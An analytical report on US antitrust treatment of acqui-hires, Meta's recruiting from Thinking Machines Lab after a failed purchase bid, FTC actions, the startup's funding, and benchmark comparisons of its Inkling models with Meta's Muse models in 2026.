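The notification law covers voting securities and assets, so a job offer requires no filing. Meta's purchase of nonvoting shares in Scale AI may not have required one either, because such shares do not normally count toward the filing threshold. They are still stock under the Clayton Act, however, so the agencies could challenge the purchase even if they were not entitled to advance notice. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the agencies can investigate and challenge deals that companies did not have to report.

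ITIF's *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) point out that some exclusive patent licenses have long required a premerger filing. That may help explain why the licenses in these deals are so often non-exclusive, as at Dreamer and in Nvidia's $20 billion deal with the chip startup Groq. The Decoder thought Dreamer's license was probably meant to avoid antitrust scrutiny. This is plausible but uncertain, because if Meta paid investors only a little more than the $56 million they had invested, even an outright purchase might have been too small to report.

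Warren and colleagues also cite a regulation against evasion, under which the agencies disregard any device used to avoid a filing and apply the law to the substance of the deal. The rule would be difficult to use against plain recruitment. If a company pays the startup nothing and receives no shares or license, there is no obvious acquisition for the rule to cover.

### The FTC and acqui-hires

The FTC had looked into acqui-hires before 2025. It opened an investigation of Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection AI, in which Microsoft paid about $650 million for access to Inflection's models and hired most of its staff. It also made informal inquiries about Amazon's deal with Adept. In January 2025, FTC staff warned in a report that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could entrench the largest firms.

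The agency's leaders became more outspoken a year later. On 15 January 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said the FTC could examine talent deals that companies had not filed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The next day Chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was beginning to examine whether acqui-hires were a way around merger review. The Star's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) lists Meta's deal with Scale as an example and notes that regulators had not yet unwound any such deal.

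In March the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public whether the filing rules adequately cover acqui-hires, and said they were considering changes to the rules. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) describes deals that leave a startup "intact but not competitively viable". The FTC was already appealing a federal judge's February decision to throw out the new filing form introduced a year earlier.

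Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that the FTC had become better at finding acqui-hires before they closed, but was still studying whether its tools were enough. He also said that companies no longer needed acqui-hires because the agency would not delay lawful deals. By then the FTC had asked questions and issued warnings, but it had not announced a new rule for acqui-hires.

The law firm Davis Polk warns that it would be hard to write a rule that covers acqui-hires without also requiring filings for ordinary business deals. A rule might, for example, cover companies that hire a startup's leaders and pay the startup for a license. That rule would apply to Meta's deal with Dreamer if the payment was large enough, but not to Meta's hiring of seven people who left Thinking Machines over several months.

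### The older case against Meta

The FTC was also suing Meta over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It argued that Meta had bought them to protect a monopoly in social networking, and wanted the court to break up the company. The trial began in April 2025, so Zuckerberg was defending those purchases around the time he approached Murati.

Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025, finding that the FTC had not proved that Meta currently held a monopoly, given competition from apps such as TikTok. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

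None of the reports on Thinking Machines links the bid or the hiring to this case. The case may have made Meta's lawyers cautious about large purchases, but it did not stop Zuckerberg from proposing one. A month after the ruling, Meta agreed to buy the AI agent company Manus for more than $2 billion, and in March 2026 it announced it would buy Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Meta's purchase of Manus also shows a risk of buying startups. WireByte's *Meta Divests Chinese AI Startup Manus Following Government Order* (2026) reports that Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds and that Meta had begun to separate the businesses.

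### A substitute for the purchase, or one source among many

The order of events suggests that Meta recruited from Thinking Machines because it could not buy the company. According to Jin and Hagey, Zuckerberg began approaching the staff after Murati said no, and Meta likewise hired Gross after Sutskever refused to sell. Meta also focused unusually heavily on Thinking Machines. It reportedly approached at least a quarter of the staff there, compared with a little over 100 of the thousands at OpenAI. If Wired's figures are right, Meta's offers to Thinking Machines staff were two to five times the highest reported at OpenAI and Google, which was $100 million.

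But Meta was hiring from every leading lab that summer. On one Friday in June it signed four OpenAI researchers, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren, according to Gurman and Wagner. None of the eleven recruits Zuckerberg named on 30 June came from Thinking Machines. Most of the startup's early staff had recently worked at OpenAI, so a company looking for people with that experience would have approached them even without a failed bid. The higher offers could also have been meant to make up for the unvested shares they would lose by leaving the startup.

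The later moves fit this second explanation better. They were spread over about six months, several came around the one-year vesting date, and Metz returned to OpenAI before joining Meta. Fried described him as the latest leading researcher to move between several rival labs. In the other direction, The Next Web reports that Soumith Chintala, who created the widely used AI software PyTorch, left Meta's FAIR lab for Thinking Machines and became its chief technology officer.

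Most likely, Meta's offers in summer 2025 were a substitute for the purchase, while most of its hires in 2026 were part of its general recruiting. There is no good evidence that Meta chose recruitment to avoid merger review. Zuckerberg first tried to buy the company, which would have required a filing, and he turned to the staff because its owner refused. The sequence also doesn't show that he wanted to damage the startup, since he had sought its researchers from the start.

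### Whether such hiring harms competition

Regulators worry mainly that a large company can remove a young competitor by taking the people who run it. Meador adds that a company might hire people to keep them from rivals, even if it has little use for them itself. Warren and colleagues predict higher prices and less innovation if the largest companies absorb the AI industry in this way.

A federal appeals court considered Meador's concern in *Universal Analytics v. MacNeal-Schwendler* (1990), holding that hiring can violate antitrust law when a company takes on employees to deny them to a competitor and not to use their skills. This would be hard to prove against Meta because Tulloch worked in its main model-building team and Gross leads engineering teams at the company. The FTC would also have to show that Meta had, or was close to having, monopoly power in a relevant market. Ferguson told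 MLex that the market for large language models was "so competitive right now".

ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues that acqui-hires rarely harm competition because technology companies hire in a large, global labor market. It adds that these deals let startups earn something from their staff and inventions, which encourages people to found more startups. It also argues that the agencies can challenge a harmful deal after it closes. This last point is weak because a court can order a company to sell shares or give up a license, but it cannot order researchers back to their old jobs. Ferguson also says that completed deals are hard to undo.

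Workers who move to another company clearly benefit, but technology companies have sometimes tried to limit such moves. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other companies over agreements not to recruit each other's staff, and Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle employees' claims that the agreements had held down their pay. Free movement also helps new companies. Murati could build Thinking Machines so quickly because OpenAI could not stop its employees from following her.

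These deals hurt investors and the people who stay behind. Scale employees and contractors lost their jobs after a deal that made others rich. If investors expect a startup's best researchers to leave without any payment to the company, they may invest less or insist on longer vesting.

A startup's investors usually receive some money in an acqui-hire, but none when a company simply recruits the staff. Stricter FTC rules for acqui-hires might lead large companies to buy startups openly, as Ferguson wants. But they might also encourage those companies to recruit the staff directly, which would leave investors worse off and regulators with no deal to review.

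## What each company had achieved by late 2026

Thinking Machines released its first language model in July 2026, after three of its six co-founders had left. Meta had released its own new model, Muse Spark, in April. Both companies released several more models over the following months, and outside testers' rankings of some of them provide some independent evidence of where each company stood by late 2026. It is much harder to tell how much the staff moves between the companies affected their progress.

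### Researchers who left Meta for Thinking Machines

Staff moved in both directions. In April 2026 TechCrunch reviewed LinkedIn profiles and found that Thinking Machines had been hiring more people from Meta than from any other employer (*Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain*). The best-known recruit was Soumith Chintala, the startup's new chief technology officer, who had spent 11 years at Meta. Another recruit, Piotr Dollár, co-wrote Segment Anything, Meta's research on software that outlines the objects in a picture. Weiyao Wang joined in April after eight years at Meta, his first employer after college, and Kenneth Li also came from Meta. The startup also hired from OpenAI, Anthropic, the self-driving car company Waymo and the coding company Cognition.

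LinkedIn profiles are a rough guide to hiring because people write their own, and some update them late or not at all. Meta is a much larger employer than OpenAI or Anthropic, so it would probably supply more recruits to any AI startup even if its staff were no more eager to leave. The finding probably applies only to people who joined after the launch, because about 20 of the startup's first 29 people came from OpenAI.

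The profiles also do not show why people left. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, left the next month to start a company. Some of the researchers who went to Thinking Machines may have disliked the changes or needed a job. If so, Murati did not have to outbid Zuckerberg for them.

### Chips and funding

Thinking Machines had about 140 employees by late April and had arranged a large supply of chips. In March Nvidia invested an undisclosed sum and agreed to deploy one gigawatt of its Vera Rubin systems for the startup over several years. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In April the startup signed a cloud deal with Google worth billions of dollars. *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain* reports that the deal gave it access to Nvidia's GB300 chips.

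Kahn and Goldman had suggested in January that young labs might lose people because they could not get enough chips. These agreements make that a weaker explanation for the engineers who left in the spring. But Nvidia's systems were to arrive over several years, so researchers may still have been short of computing power that spring.

The company then tried again to raise money. On 3 September 2026, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported talks about an investment of at least $1 billion, at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money. The outlet soon revised the investment to between $5 billion and $6 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) pointed out that most other coverage kept the first figure. The details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had briefed its own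 investors. As a shareholder, the firm was in a position to know, but it also benefits when the startup's valuation rises.

Two months later the round was still under discussion. Business Insider reported on 6 November that the investment firm Accel would lead a $5 billion round valuing the company at $40 billion before the investment, according to 孙 (2026), in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿*. On those terms the company would be worth $45 billion afterward, and the new investors would own a ninth of it.

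That valuation is more than three times the $12 billion of July 2025, but less than the $50 billion the startup was seeking at the end of that year. The $50 billion was an asking price, and there is no sign that investors ever agreed to it, so the difference may not be due to the departures.

Nvidia's role also makes the $40 billion valuation harder to interpret. If Nvidia invests $2.5 billion and the startup spends the money on Nvidia's chips, much of it returns to Nvidia as revenue. Nvidia can therefore accept a higher valuation than an investor that doesn't sell to the startup. Accel has no such reason to overpay, so its willingness to lead the round is better evidence of what the startup is worth.

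The talks matter to the people who turned Meta down in 2025. For the hypothetical researcher with 0.5% of the company, the stake would now be worth

0.005 × $40 billion = $200 million,

compared with $60 million in July 2025. That equals the smallest of the offers in Wired's story. The researcher would still need someone to buy the shares, and Nvidia's investment in March probably reduced everyone's percentage.

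The company's revenue does not appear to be public. It gives its models away, so it has to earn money from services such as Tinker, which customers use to train models. 孙 lists a price of $1.50 per million tokens (words or parts of words) for training the startup's Inkling 2 Small model on shorter texts. At that price, customers would have to train on about 667 trillion tokens to generate $1 billion of revenue, nearly 15 times the number in the training data for Inkling, the company's first language model. Customers also pay to run models, and they pay more to train on longer texts, but a $40 billion valuation depends on a much larger business than Tinker was in 2026.

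### The Inkling models

In May 2026 Thinking Machines showed a model for real-time conversation, TML-Interaction-Small, to a few partners. The model can keep track of time, so a user in a laboratory could ask it for an alert if a chemical reaction takes longer than the previous one (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company planned a public release for later that year.

Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, followed on 15 July. It uses 41 billion of those parameters for each token, a design called a mixture of experts that makes a very large model much cheaper to run. Thinking Machines trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The programmer Simon Willison noticed how little the company disclosed about that data. In *Inkling* (2026), he described the company's safety and performance document as much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs.

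Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch but partly on material generated by Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The design also drew on DeepSeek-V3, another Chinese model. Using published work is common, and it probably helped a small company catch up quickly. Inkling's results therefore don't depend only on its builders' skill.

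Thinking Machines said that Inkling was not the best model available (Constantin, 2026, *Thinking Machines Inkling*). The company meant it mainly as a starting point for businesses that wanted to train it further on their own data.

Independent tests supported that modest description. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into one score. Its *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 41, above Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra at 38 and OpenAI's older gpt-oss-120b at 24, but below the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 51.

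Inkling was also prone to making things up. On a test of factual knowledge it answered 40% of the questions correctly, and its "hallucination rate" was 63%. That rate is the share of the remaining questions to which a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. Out of 100 questions, Inkling therefore got about

- 40 right;
- 0.63 × 60 ≈ 38 wrong;
- 22 neither right nor wrong, mostly because it declined to answer.

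Two weeks later the company released Inkling Small, with 276 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 40, within a point of Inkling, which is more than three times as large (*Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling*, 2026). No open-weight model of its size or smaller scored higher, though China's DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is about as large, had the same score. Inkling Small did worse than Inkling on some tasks that require many steps, such as a simulated banking job, where it succeeded 15% of the time and Inkling 24%.

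Artificial Analysis later moved to a harder set of tests, so scores from July and November are not comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small* now gives that model a score of 10 at its "high" setting. The lower score of Inkling's successor, 31 against Inkling's 41, does not mean that the company's models had become worse.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Used per token | Score, older tests | Score, newer tests |
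|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July 2026 | 975 billion | 41 billion | 41 | |
| Inkling Small | 30 July 2026 | 276 billion | 12 billion | 40 | 13 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November 2026 | 594 billion | 17 billion | | 31 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November 2026 | 26 billion | 5.4 billion | | 20 |

The figure of 13 for Inkling Small comes from the comparison Artificial Analysis published in November. It probably differs from the 10 because of the setting or a later update to the tests.

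The second generation was a large improvement. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the new model matched Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and had a 46% success rate on a test of automating work, up from Inkling Small's 5%. It also declined to answer more often when it didn't know, which cut the hallucination rate from 61% to 27%. On 5 November it would have been the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China, but the company had not yet released the weights. The company planned to release them the following week, after outside safety tests. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored far higher, at 46.

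Inkling 2 Small improved on Inkling Small but produced about four times as many tokens per task, roughly 150,000 compared with 37,000. Customers pay for each token and wait while it is generated.

For a company that sells customization, a model's score matters less than how well it learns from a customer's data. Thinking Machines tested its models' ability to learn investment analysis, using public recordings of companies' earnings calls. It trained Inkling Small and the newer Inkling 2 Small on the same data with the same method, and averaged three runs. Inkling 2 Small needed 75 training steps to reach the level that Inkling Small reached after 200, Sun reported. The result is promising, but the company chose the task and ran the experiment itself.

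Inkling 2 Mini is small enough to run on a laptop. The model has 24 layers, which process each token in turn, and sends every token through 12 of them three times. Each token therefore passes through

12 + (12 × 3) = 48

layers, although the computer has to store only 24. Researchers call this a looped transformer.

According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), looping lets the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens. But Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) found that it used about 38% more tokens than Qwen3.8 27B, a Chinese model with the same score. Both could be true if the company was comparing the model with a version of itself without looping. Inkling 2 Mini was still cheaper and faster than Qwen3.8 27B, at $0.59 and 9 minutes per task compared with $3.53 and 38 minutes.

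OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna scored 28, eight points higher, for only $0.15 per task. Customers who just want the best answer for their money would choose Luna. Inkling 2 Mini suits people who want to keep their data on their own machines or retrain the model themselves.

### Meta's Muse models

Meta Superintelligence Labs released Muse Spark, its first model, on 8 April 2026. The model placed in the top five in Artificial Analysis's tests, a clear recovery from the poor reception of Llama 4 a year earlier. It now runs the Meta AI assistant. Meta had added image and video models by August. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a personal computer.

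Albergotti reported that Meta launched the Muse assistant and a family of open models on 8 September. Zuckerberg later said that more than 10 million people had used the assistant, according to a Fortune headline. That is a respectable start for a new product, but the figure is Meta's own and is less than 1% of the billions of people who use Meta's apps.

By early November Meta also had Muse Wonder, which competes with the startup's models on DesignArena, a ranking of how well AI models build websites. 孙 reported that Muse Wonder had 1,366 points on 5 November, compared with 1,340 for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and 1,333 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the points follow the usual Elo scale, Muse Wonder would win about 54% of direct comparisons with Inkling 2 Small, which is a small lead for a company of Meta's size over a startup. But Thinking Machines published these figures to promote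 its model, and companies pick tests on which they do well.

Thinking Machines also claims that Inkling 2 Mini beats every open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion parameters on DeepSWE, a programming test. Its charts include Muse Glimmer, but the comparison is again the startup's own, and Muse Glimmer was three months older.

Muse Spark ranked in the top five in the spring, but Meta's rivals kept releasing new models, so that ranking is a poor guide to where Meta stood by the end of the year. Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 narrowly first in late July and a new OpenAI model second in mid-November. Still, Meta had gone from a disappointing model to competitive ones in about a year.

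### What the recruits contributed at Meta

Little public information exists about what the Thinking Machines recruits did at Meta. Tulloch worked in TBD Lab, the team that builds the main language models, and Joshua Gross leads engineering teams. Tulloch delayed his departure until Muse had launched, so he probably had some part in it, but Albergotti doesn't describe his role. None of the reports connects any other recruit to a particular model.

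Most of them joined Meta too late to have played a large role in Muse Spark. Christian Gibson's and Noah Shpak's moves became public about six weeks before its release, and Gross joined only in March. Training and testing a large model usually takes months, so Meta had probably made most of the important decisions before they arrived. Tulloch had been at Meta for about six months and could have contributed more. The engineers had more time to influence the models released from August onward. Luke Metz, who came from OpenAI, started only about two weeks before the Muse assistant launched.

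The group was also very small. The seven founding team members Business Insider reported, plus Tianyi Zhang, make eight people, or less than 0.3% of the roughly 3,000 employees the division had in 2025. One good idea about training can improve a model that thousands of people work on, so a few people can matter far more than their number suggests. But this is also true of the eleven recruits Zuckerberg named in June 2025, the team from Dreamer, and the three OpenAI data-center leaders whose move Bloomberg reported in April.

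Meta's computing budget is another obvious explanation for its progress. The company planned to spend more than $600 billion on AI development in the United States over three years, according to MediaPost, or an average of more than $200 billion a year. The hypothetical $125 million a year for the five engineers hired in early 2026 is less than a thousandth of that annual average.

Meta would have released new models without the people it hired from Thinking Machines. It had been releasing Llama models since 2023, and it set up Meta Superintelligence Labs more than three months before Tulloch arrived. To credit the recruits with part of Muse's success, an outsider would need to know what they built and how the models would have turned out without them. A technical paper that listed each person's work would help only with the first question.

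Tulloch soon left Meta. The press does not appear to have reported any other departures among the seven so far.

### Whether the departures hurt Thinking Machines

TechStory (2026) listed "product stagnation" among the effects of the departures and wrote that losing engineers like Gross delays work on Tinker. It also described the hires as a way for Meta to get "the blueprints of the competition". Taken literally, that would mean stealing trade secrets, which Thinking Machines has not publicly accused anyone of doing.

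Thinking Machines showed its conversation model in May and released four language models between July and November, despite the prediction that it would stagnate. In January, just after Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz left, it had not been training a large general-purpose model of its own, according to Alex Heath's sources. Six months later it released one that led American open-weight models. The remaining staff, with new colleagues such as Chintala, were evidently able to do the work.

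The departures may still have hurt Thinking Machines. Metz and Tulloch had worked on the largest training runs at OpenAI, and with their help Inkling might have come out sooner or scored closer to the best Chinese models. Murati and her senior staff also had to spend time replacing people and reassuring investors. Nobody outside the company can measure these effects, because they cannot see how it would have done if it had kept its founders.

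Some of the departures may even have helped Thinking Machines. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz had wanted Murati to make a deal with another company, and after they left she no longer had to argue with them about it. An independent company with one agreed plan might well move faster than a more talented one whose leaders disagree. This is also speculation, but it fits the timing at least as well as the idea that losing them crippled the company.

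Comparing the startup's releases with its plans would be a fairer test. The Decoder reported in January that the startup intended to release its own models and a consumer voice assistant later in 2026. It released the models, but by May its conversation technology had reached only selected partners. Even if the voice assistant came out late, the cause could have been lost staff, a shortage of chips or a hard technical problem.
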